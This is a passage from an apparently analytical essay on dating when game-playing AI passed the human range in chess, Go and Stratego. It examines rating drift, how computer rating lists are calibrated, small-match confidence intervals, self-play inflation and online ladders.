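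This rise helps explain why many more players now have very high ratings. Nobody was rated 2700 in 1981, but 45 players were about 30 years later. On this evidence, the newer players are as strong as their ratings indicate. The rise also makes "champion" a much higher anchor than it used to be. Assuming that programs improved at a steady pace, they reached Staunton's level in about 1984, 22 years before they passed Kasparov's.

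### Objections to intrinsic ratings

Regan and Haworth set Rybka to look 13 half-moves ahead, and estimated that it played at about 2650 to 2700 at that setting. This made it weaker than the best players whose games it evaluated, so some of the "errors" it found may have been good moves that it rated too low. Using the same program for every decade should reduce this problem when comparing decades, unless recent players, who prepare with chess programs, choose more of the moves that programs rate highly.

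Memorized openings are another difficulty. Regan and Haworth skipped the first eight moves of each game, but players have often memorized many more than that. Regan and colleagues consider the objection that Anatoly Karpov and Viktor Korchnoi, two leading players of the 1970s, would have played 50 to 100 points better with modern databases. They reply that they are measuring the quality of the moves, whatever their source. That standard is right for comparing people with programs, which also use stored openings, but would be wrong for comparing natural talent.

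Playing style may also affect intrinsic ratings. Regan and colleagues acknowledge that their model may favor careful positional players over attacking ones, because it doesn't measure how difficult a player makes the game for the opponent. At the 2011 Canadian Open, one player's intrinsic rating was 443 points below their performance rating (the rating that matched their results), and another's was 449 points above. But across the 32 players with both ratings, the average intrinsic and performance ratings differed by only 31 points. Intrinsic ratings are therefore much more reliable for large groups than for one player in one event.

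Voigt repeated the analysis with a stronger program, Stockfish, and more than 300,000 games. For players with similar ratings, the average error per move hardly changed between 1993 and 2004. It then fell, both in the opening and later in the game. Voigt concluded that a player in 2019 was stronger than one with the same rating in 2000. This is compatible with Regan and Haworth's result, because their most recent games were from 2009. Voigt attributes the change to the lower rating floor, and the timing fits, but players were also learning from better chess programs during those years.

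### The 2024 change to FIDE ratings

Sonas argued in an October 2023 report that FIDE ratings had become too spread out. In games from 2022 and 2023 between players in neighboring 200-point groups below 2000, the lower-rated players were on average 188 to 196 points below their opponents. At that gap they should have scored 25% or 26%, but they scored 34%, which corresponds to a gap of about 117 points. Sonas estimated that the range from 1000 to 2000 covered only 600 points' worth of skill, or about three 75% steps instead of five.

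Grandmaster Bartłomiej Macieja, one of Regan's co-authors, suggested that fast-improving young players might explain the mismatch. Sonas therefore used only players aged 20 to 38, whose results matched their ratings on average. In one analysis, this reduced the estimated stretching from 42% to 38%, so young and old players explained only a small part of it.

Sonas also argued that deflation had reached elite players. The number rated 2600 or higher fell from 269 in November 2020 to 234 in October 2023, and the number rated 2200 or higher had fallen every year since 2018. Regan and colleagues had fitted a logistic growth model to the number of master-level players, and it predicted that the number would level off at about 22,250 rather than fall. But the counts could also have fallen because players at these levels were getting weaker. The falling error rates that Voigt reported are better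 evidence of deflation because they measure play directly.

In 2024, FIDE made a one-time change based on Sonas's proposal. According to vladchess, in *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, every player below 2000 received

0.4 × (2000 − old rating)

extra points. A rating of 1000 became 1400, 1500 became 1700, and 2000 stayed the same. FIDE also raised the floor from 1000 to 1400. Grandmaster Michał Krasenkow had warned that adding so many points could cause inflation. Sonas replied with a simulation that replayed real results as if the change had happened in January 2017. By January 2023, the number of players rated 2600 or higher would have risen by 1 instead of falling by 42.

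The change shortened the measured human range, although nobody's play changed. The distance from the floor to Carlsen's record of 2882 fell from 1,882 points to 1,482. Assuming steady progress again, programs reached 1000 in about 1962 and 1400 in about 1971. If the crossing starts when programs reached FIDE's lowest published rating and ends in 2006, FIDE's 2024 decision would shorten it from 44 years to 35.

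Converting every old rating with FIDE's formula wouldn't make ratings comparable over time. Sonas thinks most of the stretching built up over the previous decade or so, which means a 1400 from the 1970s may have represented more skill than a 1400 from 2023 even before conversion.

Ratings have continued to fall since the change. vladchess found that the average fell by about one point a month between March 2024 and June 2025, and that the rating needed to be in the top 1% also fell. vladchess interprets this as continuing deflation, but about 3,500 new players joined each month, and an influx of weak players lowers both figures even if every rating is accurate. Showing deflation would require comparing actual scores with expected scores, as Sonas did, or comparing move quality, as Voigt did.

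### How computer ratings are tied to human ones

The 2006 crossing date also depends on the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rating list, which put Rybka at 2902. SSDF members played programs against one another at home, at tournament speed. The association aligned the list with human ratings using games between computers and people in serious tournaments. It had several hundred of these games by the mid-1990s.

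It matched the list to Swedish ratings and estimated that American ratings were about 150 points higher for the same skill. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes inflation in chess ratings as suspected but unproven, and drift between FIDE and national federation ratings as proven.

The association repeatedly decided that its list was too high. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page gives the corrections.

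| Year | Points subtracted from the list |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 49, then another 23 |
| 1986 | 17 to 22 |
| 1987 | about 3 |
| 1988 | about 18 |
| 1989 | about 70 |
| 2000 | 100 |

The 100-point correction in 2000 moves the date when AI crossed the top of the human range from 2002 to 2006. The top program at the end of 2002, Deep Fritz 7, was rated 2759. Without the correction it would have been rated 2859, just above Kasparov's 2851. The shift is four years, rather than the about two that the average pace would suggest, because the leading rating rose by only 49 points between the end of 2002 and the end of 2005. If the association had subtracted 200 points instead of 100, the crossing date would have been 2008.

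As programs improved, fewer people could give them a meaningful game, so the list's link to human players weakened. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) was based on 162,991 games by 435 computers. When the association moved to faster computers, it connected them to the list by playing them against the old ones. Recent ratings therefore depended on a long chain of computer games that was linked to human players only near its beginning. The association stopped publishing the list at the end of 2023.

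CCRL, another list of chess programs, has a similar problem. In the forum discussion *CCRL scaling versus human player* (2019), the user xr_a_y asked for strong players to play mid-level programs so that someone could match the list to FIDE ratings. Another user replied that the machines of the 1980s and 1990s had played in more tournaments with people than current programs did.

Subtracting a fixed number of points may not be enough to align the two kinds of list. Before the SSDF correction in 2000, Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that the strongest programs' ratings were too high and the weakest ones' too low. Tomic's explanation was that programs have much the same strengths, which exaggerates the gaps between them. A rule of thumb in the forum discussion *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* corrects for this kind of stretching:

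FIDE rating = 0.70 × CCRL rating + 840

By this rule, a rating of 2800 is equivalent on both lists, but a CCRL rating of 2100 corresponds to 2310 on FIDE's scale. A program that plays at master level, 2200 on FIDE's scale, would have a CCRL rating of only about 1943. Anyone who waited for a program to reach 2200 on CCRL would date master-level play too late, even though the two scales match at 2800.

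Ratings also depend on the method used to calculate them. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped design Rybka 3, compares CCRL with a similar list called CEGT. He reports that the lists roughly agree at around 3500, but that CCRL rates most programs in the 2100–2400 range about 200 to 250 points higher. He attributes the difference to the software that fits the ratings. The difference amounts to five or six years of progress at the average pace in chess.

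People are still trying to find a better way to link computer ratings to human ones. The Computer Chess Index (2026) has programs play on Lichess, a chess website, to compare its scale with the site's ratings. So far, a difference of 100 points on the index corresponds to about 55 points on Lichess. According to the index, the two scales are not directly comparable. A Lichess rating would also still need to be converted to a FIDE rating.

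### What a rating of 3500 can mean

No human has been rated within 600 points of 3500, so a rating that high mainly predicts results against other programs on the same list. In *Real engine ELO* (2026), a forum discussion started by De Billoëz, users tried to explain why Stockfish 17.1 had a CCRL rating of almost 3800 in blitz (very fast games) but about 3600 in slower games. John Kominek, who tests chess programs, replied that the two lists are separate pools. Faster games contain more mistakes, which widens the gaps between programs.

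If both numbers were FIDE ratings, a player rated 2850 who never beat either version would draw one game in 38 against the 3600 version and one in 119 against the 3800 version. Nobody has played enough such games to test either prediction.

Kominek also argued that computer lists don't inflate the way human ones can. Testers fit all the ratings at once, so the lists don't gain or lose points as players join and retire. But the scale can still stretch or shrink depending on which programs play one another and how fast they play.

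Draws may put a ceiling on chess ratings. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so even a perfect player would fail to beat a strong enough opponent. The formula by Regan and colleagues gives a player who makes no errors a rating of 3571. Stockfish is rated above that on both CCRL lists, so either CCRL points differ from FIDE points or the formula fails at that level. The formula could well fail, because Regan and colleagues fitted it to players rated no higher than 2700 and used Rybka's judgment as the standard of perfection. *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026) suggests a ceiling of about 4000, and a reader's comment puts it at 3700 to 3800, but both are rough guesses.

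The best programs are clearly stronger than any human, but how much stronger is harder to say. A rating of 3500, taken at face value, is 618 points above Carlsen's peak, so the lists would have to be wrong by more than that to put the program below that peak. The rule of thumb for CCRL cuts the lead to 408 points.

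## How much can a few games against top players show?

When a program plays a champion directly, nobody has to link a computer rating list to a human one. But these matches are short, and the results of a few games can be consistent with very different gaps in strength.

### From a score to a rating

A performance rating is the rating that would make a player's score in a given set of games the expected one. Ismail (2023), in *Performance rating in chess, tennis, and other contexts*, derives it by solving the Elo formula backwards. For a player who scores m points in n games, it is

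average rating of opponents + 400 × log10(m / (n − m))

If the opponents differ a lot in strength, using their average rating can mislead. *LLM CHESS* (2025), which rates language models that play chess, instead searches for the rating at which a model's expected scores from all its games add up to its actual score.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in 1997. The ratio of their scores is 1.4, and 400 times its base-10 logarithm (0.146) is 58, so Deep Blue performed 58 Elo points better than Kasparov.

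*Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions* (2017) calculates the uncertainty in the average score per game, then converts it to rating points. Deep Blue won two games, drew three and lost one, for an average of 0.583. The standard deviation of the six results is 0.344, and dividing by the square root of 6 gives a standard error of 0.140. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.308 to 0.858. In rating points, that is about −140 to +310, so Kasparov could have been clearly stronger than Deep Blue or much weaker.

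Even this interval is probably too narrow, because six games are too few to estimate the standard deviation well. Using the t distribution, the usual correction for small samples, widens it to about −250 to +660. The formula in *LLM CHESS* gives about −220 to +340, but it treats every game as a win or a loss, which overstates how much results vary by chance when many games end in draws.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, 4–1 in March 2016. That score corresponds to a lead of 241 Elo points. Because there were no draws, we can use the binomial distribution to calculate an exact 95% interval for AlphaGo's chance of winning each game. The interval runs from 28%, where AlphaGo would win four or more games out of five only 2.5% of the time, to 99.5%, where it would win four or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Those chances correspond to rating differences of about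 −160 and +920 points.

### Unbeaten records

Like the Bradley-Terry model, this formula gives no finite rating for a perfect score. But a perfect score does give a lower bound on the program's chance of winning each game. If that chance were below 0.05^(1/n), the program would have less than a 5% chance of winning n games in a row.

| Straight wins | Lowest plausible chance per game | Lowest plausible lead |
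|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | −94 |
| 5 | 55% | +34 |
| 10 | 74% | +183 |
| 20 | 86% | +317 |
| 60 | 95% | +516 |

The last row applies to AlphaGo Master, a later version that won 60 straight online games against professionals between December 29, 2016 and January 4, 2017. The professionals varied in strength, so its lead over the best of them may have been smaller than 516 points.

The same version beat Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017, which is used as the date when AI finished crossing the human range in Go. Those three games alone are compatible with AlphaGo being 94 points weaker than Ke. The 60 online games are much better evidence that it was stronger.

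Estimating a single rating from a perfect score requires an extra assumption. Ismail chooses the rating at which a player would have a 75% chance of getting that score. Against opponents averaging 2700, this gives 3099 for three straight wins and 3191 for five, while FIDE's method adds a notional 800 points and gives 3500 in both cases. For 60 straight wins, Ismail's method puts the player 927 points above the opponents, but assuming a 50% chance instead would reduce that lead to 774.

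Another way to get a finite number is to use a prior, an assumption made in advance. Jerdee and Newman's, for example, is that extreme strengths are unlikely. One common prior has the same effect as adding an imaginary win and loss to the record. AlphaGo Master's 60–0 becomes 61–1, a lead of 714 points. A more skeptical prior, equivalent to adding five wins and five losses, gives 446. Because estimates for the same 60 games range from 446 to 927, the lower bound is safer to report.

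### Errors that the intervals leave out

These intervals assume that the games are independent and that each player's chances stay the same throughout. In 1996, Kasparov lost his first game against an earlier version of Deep Blue, studied its play, and won the match 4–2, so his chances were probably better by the end than at the start.

In 1997, an early game seems to have hurt Kasparov instead. Schaeffer and Plaat recount in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that he resigned game 2 in a position he could have drawn. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3 and Deep Blue's rating lead would have been zero. Kasparov later wrote that the game "left a scar in my memory" and spoiled his concentration in the games that followed. In game 6, he made a well-known opening mistake on move 7 and resigned after 19 moves. But Deep Blue could also have drawn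 game 1, which would have raised its lead to 120 points.

Deep Blue also changed between games and between matches. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) explain in *Deep Blue* that they chose its openings before each game, partly according to the state of the match, and could make last-minute corrections. Between the two matches, they redesigned its chess chips and added features in response to problems in the 1996 games. Combining the matches would double the sample to 12 games and put Deep Blue 29 rating points behind Kasparov, but it would mix results from different versions of the machine.

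Kasparov had few of Deep Blue's games to study. The full 1996 machine had played only six games under tournament conditions, all against him, and the 1997 version was new. Deep Blue could draw on a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. Its builders had also prepared openings specifically for Kasparov, though Campbell and colleagues report that none of those openings came up.

After the match, Kasparov complained that IBM, which built Deep Blue, had controlled the playing conditions and had not given him the printouts he asked for of the machine's calculations. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had a point, since IBM was both his opponent and the sponsor, but they noted that this hadn't bothered him in 1996, when he won. They believed that Kasparov had played better than Deep Blue in 1997 and that the machine had not yet shown it could beat other top grandmasters.

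Kasparov demanded a rematch of ten games over 20 days, with records of ten earlier Deep Blue games to study. That would have been fairer but not very precise. With an even score and half the games drawn, the interval would still have been about 160 rating points either way.

Lee Sedol had a similar problem. He could study AlphaGo's 5–0 win over the European champion, Fan Hui, from October 2015, but the program had become much stronger by the time he played it in March. Lee lost the first three games, won the fourth, and led for a while in the fifth. He seems to have been learning how to play against AlphaGo, but the order of the results is weak evidence of this, because if a program loses one of five independent games, the loss will come in the last two 40% of the time. If Lee had won the fifth game, the match score would have implied a rating lead of 70 points for AlphaGo instead of 241.

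Time limits and fatigue affect humans and programs differently. Lee played five games in seven days, with two hours per game plus short overtime periods. In game 4 of the 1997 match, Kasparov ran short of time and simplified into an ending that looked winning, but Deep Blue drew. A program doesn't get tired, though a shorter time limit can weaken it by giving it less time to calculate.

### A longer match at Stratego

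A 2025 match at Stratego, a board wargame in which players hide the identities of their pieces, avoided several of these problems. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) tested their program Ataraxos over 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. They spread the games over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare. They told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could keep exploiting any weakness he found. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

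Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. Its score of 85% corresponds to a lead of 301 rating points, with a rough 95% interval from +170 to +620. Unlike the intervals for Deep Blue and AlphaGo, this one is entirely above zero.

Sokota and colleagues warn that the games were not independent, because Niemeijer could change his approach as he went. That should mostly have helped him, so the program's true lead may be larger. But the time limit may have inflated the lead, because each player had 15 minutes per game plus three free seconds per move, and Ataraxos needed only about 1.26 seconds for a move.

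They also tested a version for Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, in four series of 50 games. In the first three series, the program chose its moves without searching ahead.

| Opponent's world rank | Program | Wins, losses, draws | Lead | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Without search | 29, 17, 4 | 85 | −6 to +190 |
| 3 | Without search | 36, 12, 2 | 182 | +86 to +313 |
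| 1 (Niemeijer) | Without search | 26, 21, 3 | 35 | −59 to +134 |
| 1 (Niemeijer) | With search | 31, 14, 5 | 123 | +33 to +233 |

Even 50 games couldn't show whether the version without search was better than Niemeijer. Sokota and colleagues write that the version with search did substantially better against him, but the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be luck. However, Niemeijer had already learned about the program's starting positions in the earlier series, which would hide some of the improvement.

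A long series against weaker opponents can also mislead. In 2022, Google DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash won 42 of 50 online games. If the other eight were losses, its lead over its opponents was 288 points, almost the same as Ataraxos's lead over Niemeijer. But according to Sokota and colleagues, DeepNash's opponents were far below the top human level. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it, including Niemeijer, won.

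### How many games are enough?

A 50-point rating lead gives an expected score of 57.1%. The number of games needed to distinguish this from 50% depends on how many are draws. If half are draws, the stronger player wins about 32% of games and loses about 18%. Draws reduce the variation in score from game to game, so fewer games are needed when draws are more common.

| Share of games drawn | Games for a 57.1% score to rule out equality | Games for an 80% chance of detecting the lead |
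|---|---|---|
| None | 185 | 380 |
| 30% | 130 | 260 |
| 50% | 90 | 185 |
| 80% | 35 | 70 |

The middle column assumes that the stronger player scores exactly 57.1%. The actual score will fall short of that about half the time, so the last column is the better guide for planning a match. At the pace Kasparov proposed, one game every two days, 185 games would take about a year. Both the player and the program could change considerably in that time.

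An uncertain rating makes the crossing date uncertain too. At their average pace of 43 points a year, machines would have drawn level with Kasparov around 1990 if Deep Blue was really 310 points ahead of him in 1997, or around 2000 if it was 140 points behind. Kasparov's win in 1996 makes the early date unlikely, although that match also had only six games.

The interval for Deep Blue is 450 points wide, which is 22% of the distance from a beginner's 800 to Kasparov's 2851. If progress is steady, the timing is uncertain by 22% of the time AI takes to cross that range, whether that is 50 years or five. An even score over 100 games, half of them drawn, would give an interval about 97 points wide, or 5% of the range.

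A short match is also little help in checking a rating list. In October 2002, Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz 7, which topped the Swedish list at the end of that year. Each side won two games. The interval for their rating difference is about 186 points either way, so the match can't show whether the list needed the 100-point correction that moves the chess crossing date from 2002 to 2006.

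A clear AI loss followed by a clear AI win can date when AI passed the best human players better than one close match can. In Stratego, most of the top players who faced DeepNash beat it in 2023, and Ataraxos won decisively against Niemeijer by August 2025. If DeepNash was the best program in 2023, AI passed the top of the human range within about two years, even though the size of Ataraxos's lead is uncertain by hundreds of rating points.

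## What do self-play rating curves say about strength against humans?

A self-play rating comes from games among versions of one program, or among different programs, with no human players. Programs can play each other so fast that a shortage of games need not limit these ratings, as it does in matches with champions. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days of training. However, it is hard to work out what a self-play rating means for strength against people.

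### How the curves are made

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only from its own games. To plot its rating over training, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues saved a version every 1,000 training steps and had different versions play one another at 0.4 seconds a move (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). They then used the BayesElo program to fit ratings to all the results at once.

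Those games measure only the differences in strength between versions. To place the curve on a scale, Silver and colleagues added games against older programs and fixed those programs' ratings at values from earlier work. For the final ratings, they ran a separate tournament with five seconds per move. They also included the results of two matches against people, because the ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

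| Version | Published rating | Results against people |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 5185 | None |
| AlphaGo Master | 4858 | 60–0 online, 3–0 against Ke Jie |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without looking ahead | 3055 | None |

The fit included two matches against humans, one played by AlphaGo Fan and one by AlphaGo Lee, for ten games in all. Every rating above 3739 therefore depends on games between programs.

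A table in the forum discussion *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* puts the top human at about 3600 on this scale. That would place AlphaGo Zero 1,585 points ahead, so the human would score about one point in 9,200 games. Master would be 1,258 points ahead. Master's 60 straight wins are consistent with that lead, but also with a much smaller one.

AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess and shogi as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) rated its versions at one second per move, using a different outside program as the anchor for each game: Stockfish for chess, Elmo for shogi and AlphaGo Lee for Go. The chess curve is therefore linked to human players only through Stockfish's rating, which has the problems of computer lists described earlier.

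### The 89-in-100 result

After its 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 in games with two hours a side. That is a lead of

400 × log10(89 / 11) = 363 points

with a 95% interval from about 250 to 490. The published ratings, based on much faster games, are 327 points apart and predict 87 wins in 100, so the two tests agree well.

Grace combines this result with Master's win over Ke Jie to argue that Go AI was better than the best human player by 2017. By this argument, if Master would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, AlphaGo Zero would have won more than half. In rating terms, AlphaGo Zero would have been at least as strong as Ke even if Master had been up to 363 points weaker than him.

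This works only if Elo differences add up across opponents, so that a 363-point lead over Master is also worth 363 points against Ke.

### Why self-play gains can mislead

Versions of one program tend to share weaknesses. If they all misjudge a certain kind of attack and never use it, their ratings can keep rising in games against one another while an outside program that uses the attack keeps beating them. A new version may also have learned to exploit its predecessor's mistakes, which other opponents don't make.

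Luck can push a curve upward too. Leela Zero, a public project that copied AlphaGo Zero's method, promoted a new version if it won at least 55% of 400 games against the current best. In *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, a forum discussion started by the user chut, another user calculates that a version no stronger than its parent has about a 1 in 39 chance of passing. If it passed, its rating would rise by at least 35 points. If the project tested 390 such versions, about ten would pass, and the curve would rise by 350 points or more with no improvement in play. AlphaGo Zero used a similar rule to choose which version generated its training games, but its published curve came from the separate fit described above.

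Errors build up when each version plays only the one before it, even if a project accepts every version. A 400-game match between near-equals with no draws has a standard error of about 17 points, and the total over 100 such matches has a standard error of about 174 points. These errors are as likely to lower the curve as to raise it.

Sometimes no set of ratings fits the results. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports cycles of three or more networks in which each regularly beat the next, a pattern called intransitivity. If each of three networks beat the next 60% of the time, adding up the rating leads around the cycle would put a network 211 points above itself. SAI's developers found these cycles on a small 7×7 board and thought the problem was mostly specific to that board size.

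Self-play can also understate progress. If a programmer fixes a flaw that the program's own versions never exploit, its results will improve little in self-play but may improve a lot against opponents that exploit the flaw. A contributor to the forum discussion *Issue with self play testing* warns of underestimates for this reason.

### Self-play gains compared with other tests

Leela Zero's developers regularly tested it against a fixed version of ELF OpenGo, another Go program. Between May 4 and July 30, 2018, Leela Zero's self-play rating rose by 1,114 points. According to figures that the user Uberdude posted in chut's discussion, ELF's lead over it shrank from 468 points to 236. Leela Zero therefore gained only 232 points against ELF, about a fifth of its self-play gain.

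Leela Zero's training included some of ELF's games, so ELF wasn't a fully independent opponent. The gain could have been different against a program whose games weren't in the training data.

Leela Chess Zero, a similar project for chess, had a worse result in May 2018. Its official self-play ratings put network 303 at 311 points above network 223. In *LCZero* (2018), the tester Albert Silver reports playing hundreds of games between selected versions and finding that network 303 was 57 points weaker than network 223. It protected its king less well. Another user pointed out that the project accepted every new network, including weaker ones, and that the ratings were useful only for checking recent progress. Silver started games from a small set of prepared openings, which the official tests didn't use, and this may explain part of the difference.

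Conventional chess programs show a milder effect. In Jouni's forum discussion *Stockfish testing*, a Stockfish developer estimates that rating changes in self-play are about twice as large as those against other programs. He considers this an advantage, because detecting a difference twice as large needs about a quarter as many games. He had never seen a change that helped in self-play but failed against other opponents. In another discussion, *self test*, the programmer Martin Sedlak reports that about half of his self-play gains showed up on the CCRL rating list. The developer of FabChess, another chess program, usually saw equal gains in both.

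| Program | Points gained elsewhere per 100 in self-play | Other test |
|---|---|---|
| FabChess | about 100 | Other chess programs |
| Stockfish | about 50 | Other chess programs |
| Sedlak's program | about 50 | CCRL list |
| Leela Zero | 21 | ELF |
| Leela Chess Zero | −18 | Its own earlier version |

We can test Grace's argument with these ratios. Master's 3–0 win over Ke is compatible with Master being up to 94 points weaker than him. If it was that much weaker, AlphaGo Zero would match Ke only if at least 94 points of its 363-point lead over Master carried over to play against humans. At Stockfish's ratio, about 180 points would carry over, which is enough, but at Leela Zero's, only about 76 would. Stockfish's ratio is more plausible here, because Leela Zero's probably reflects lucky promotions over many versions, which can't inflate the result of a single 100-game match.

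Master's 60 online wins already support the 2017 date, though, so it doesn't really depend on the argument. Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's own lead over humans rely on self-play ratings because it has no published games against people.

### Varied opponents and outside anchors

One remedy is to rate versions against many different opponents. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the Go program KataGo, based its ratings on about 21,000 games. KataGo's versions played a wide range of Leela Zero networks, with more games where the result was harder to predict, and ELF played both programs. In three separate 400-game matches, KataGo came out 69, 81 and 96 points ahead of ELF, each with a margin of error of about 36 points. These tests would catch a version that had only learned to beat its parent. But all the programs had learned in similar ways, so they could share weaknesses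 that people might find.

Comparing such results with human strength still requires an anchor whose strength relative to humans is known. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) shows how much the choice of anchor can matter. It estimates the strength of a copy of AlphaZero that had never played a human, using a rating list on which the top human was rated 3845.

| Anchor program | Anchor's distance below AlphaZero | AlphaZero's estimated rating |
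|---|---|---|
| Pachi, at a low search setting | 1,868 | 3813 |
| Pachi, at a higher setting | 1,230 | 3419 |
| GnuGo | 2,099 | 3174 |

Depending on the anchor, the same program ranks as nearly the best player in the world or as roughly the 300th best. All three anchors are more than 1,200 points weaker than AlphaZero, so small errors in the model can have large effects on the estimates. A fourth estimate, which compared the program with Lee Sedol through several AlphaGo versions, put it slightly above Lee.

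The same work had more success with KataGo playing without search. It started from ELF's 20–0 record against four top professionals and assumed ELF would beat the best human at least 90% of the time. From there, a series of comparisons between programs gave KataGo a rating of about 2738, the level of a weak professional. On the Go server KGS, a slightly older version playing without search ranked among some of Europe's top 100 players, so the two methods roughly agree.

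Estimating a rating from several anchors is safer than relying on one. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) examined 34 chess programs written by AI agents, 15 of which included a script to estimate their own rating. Eleven of those estimates were 200 to 1,100 points too high, and four were within 150 points of an outside assessment. Two of those four were based on at least 100 games against each of several strength settings.

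A program's rating depends partly on which other programs are in the pool. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the ratings of unchanged programs could shift significantly when other programs joined or left the tests. It warns that adding redundant programs can distort ratings even if the anchor stays fixed.

### Handicap games

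A handicap makes games against a much stronger program closer, so we can estimate its lead from the results instead of only setting a minimum. In Go, the weaker player usually starts with extra stones on the board, and the gap between the two sides is the handicap at which they win equally often.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. He lost the first game badly and won the third by 11.5 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values the two stones at about 17 points and reports that he won the second game by 4.5. KataGo therefore made up about 12.5 points of its deficit in the second game and 5.5 in the third. These margins are only a rough guide, since a player who is ahead may give up points to make a win safer.

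The match suggests that the best human needs a handicap of about two stones against a current program, but three games are too few to tell whether the right number is one, two or three. The conditions also favored Shin, who had five hours per game plus 30 seconds a move in overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't compute during his turns.

Handicap results are hard to convert into Elo points. *Adversarial Policies* estimates that KataGo, at a modest search setting, was about 655 points above the top human in 2022. If a two-stone handicap offsets that lead, each stone is worth about 330 points. Ravera puts one rank among strong amateurs at about 190 points, so 330 for a stone at the top is not absurd. But KataGo probably searched much more deeply in 2026, which would widen the gap and therefore raise the value of each stone.

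A program may also play badly from a losing position. A user in *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* recalls that Leela Zero beat a professional decisively in an even game and again when giving a two-stone handicap, then lost easily at three stones after "going silly". The user thought a human who had won so convincingly at two stones would also have won at three. If a program plays worse when it starts behind, a handicap match will understate its lead in even games.

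### Training hours and calendar years

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played much like a human beginner, according to Silver and colleagues. After 36 hours, it had passed AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat Lee Sedol. This improvement took about 33 hours, whereas AI as a whole took between 30 and 49 years to cross the human range in Go.

The hours cover only a single training run, which decades of work on algorithms and hardware had made possible. They also depend on how many chips are used. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours, but it used 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips to generate its games. A single chip would have needed about 20,000 hours, or more than two years, to generate as many games.

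A training curve can show how one method moves through the human range. AlphaGo Zero, for example, didn't stall for long at human level. But such a curve can't show how many years AI took to cross that range, because it covers only a few days. Measuring that requires the date when a program first reached each anchor, and AlphaGo Master had already beaten the best professionals before AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017.

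Self-play inflation matters more when a project improves its program over months or years. If Leela Zero had been 500 points below the best human in May 2018, it would have closed the gap in 39 days at the pace of its self-play rating, but in about six months at the pace of its results against ELF.

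## What does a rank on an online ladder show?

Self-play ratings involve no human opponents, and matches against champions involve only one or two. An online ladder ranks everyone who plays a game's competitive mode, so a program that joins one can face many people and be ranked alongside them. But its rank also depends on who is on the ladder and how much they know about the program.

### Matchmaking ratings and leagues

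A matchmaking rating is the number an online game uses to pair players of similar strength. It rises after wins and falls after losses, much like an Elo rating. Blizzard, the company behind StarCraft II, also tracks how uncertain each rating is. According to Blizzard's *StarCraft II Ladder Update* (2015), its system needs around 25 games to rate a new player with confidence.

Online ladders are designed to pair players of similar strength, so most players win about half their games, whatever their level. We can therefore learn little about a program's skill from its win rate unless we also know how strong its opponents were.

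StarCraft II sorts players into seven leagues, from Bronze to Grandmaster. Some of the boundaries depend on how players rank against each other instead of a fixed level of skill. Blizzard first filled its Master League with the top 2% of players from the league below, and Nethaera's *Grandmaster League Preview and FAQ* limits Grandmaster to the top 200 players in each region. If everyone improves, reaching the same league takes more skill. The meaning of a Grandmaster rank also depends on the size of the region, because 200 players are 0.2% of a region with 100,000 players but 1% of a region with 20,000.

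Many games start a new season every few months. In StarCraft II, the standings reset but the hidden ratings carry over, as Blizzard's *2016 Ladder Season 1 Begins* (2016) explains. Other games change the ratings too. Guild Wars 2 Wiki's *PvP League* gives that game's formula:

starting rating = (old rating + 1200) / 2

At the start of a new season, players rated 1800 and 1600 restart at 1500 and 1400, which halves the gap between them although neither player's skill has changed. They then play ten placement matches to get a new rating. A program tested early in a season could face many opponents whose ratings have not yet settled.

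A StarCraft II rating can also be out of date, because players who stop playing keep their old ratings even if their skill fades. Blizzard used to lower inactive players' ratings, but dropped the rule in 2015 because it had distorted other players' ratings. Blizzard's *Patch 3.4* does require Grandmaster players to play at least ten games every three weeks to stay in that league.

A ladder percentile counts only ranked players, so it usually leaves out people who play only casually, have quit, or play in other regions. If 180 of 90,000 ranked players are ahead of a program, it is at the 99.8th percentile. A stricter activity rule that removed 45,000 of the players below it would lower it to the 99.6th.

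### AlphaStar on the StarCraft II ladder

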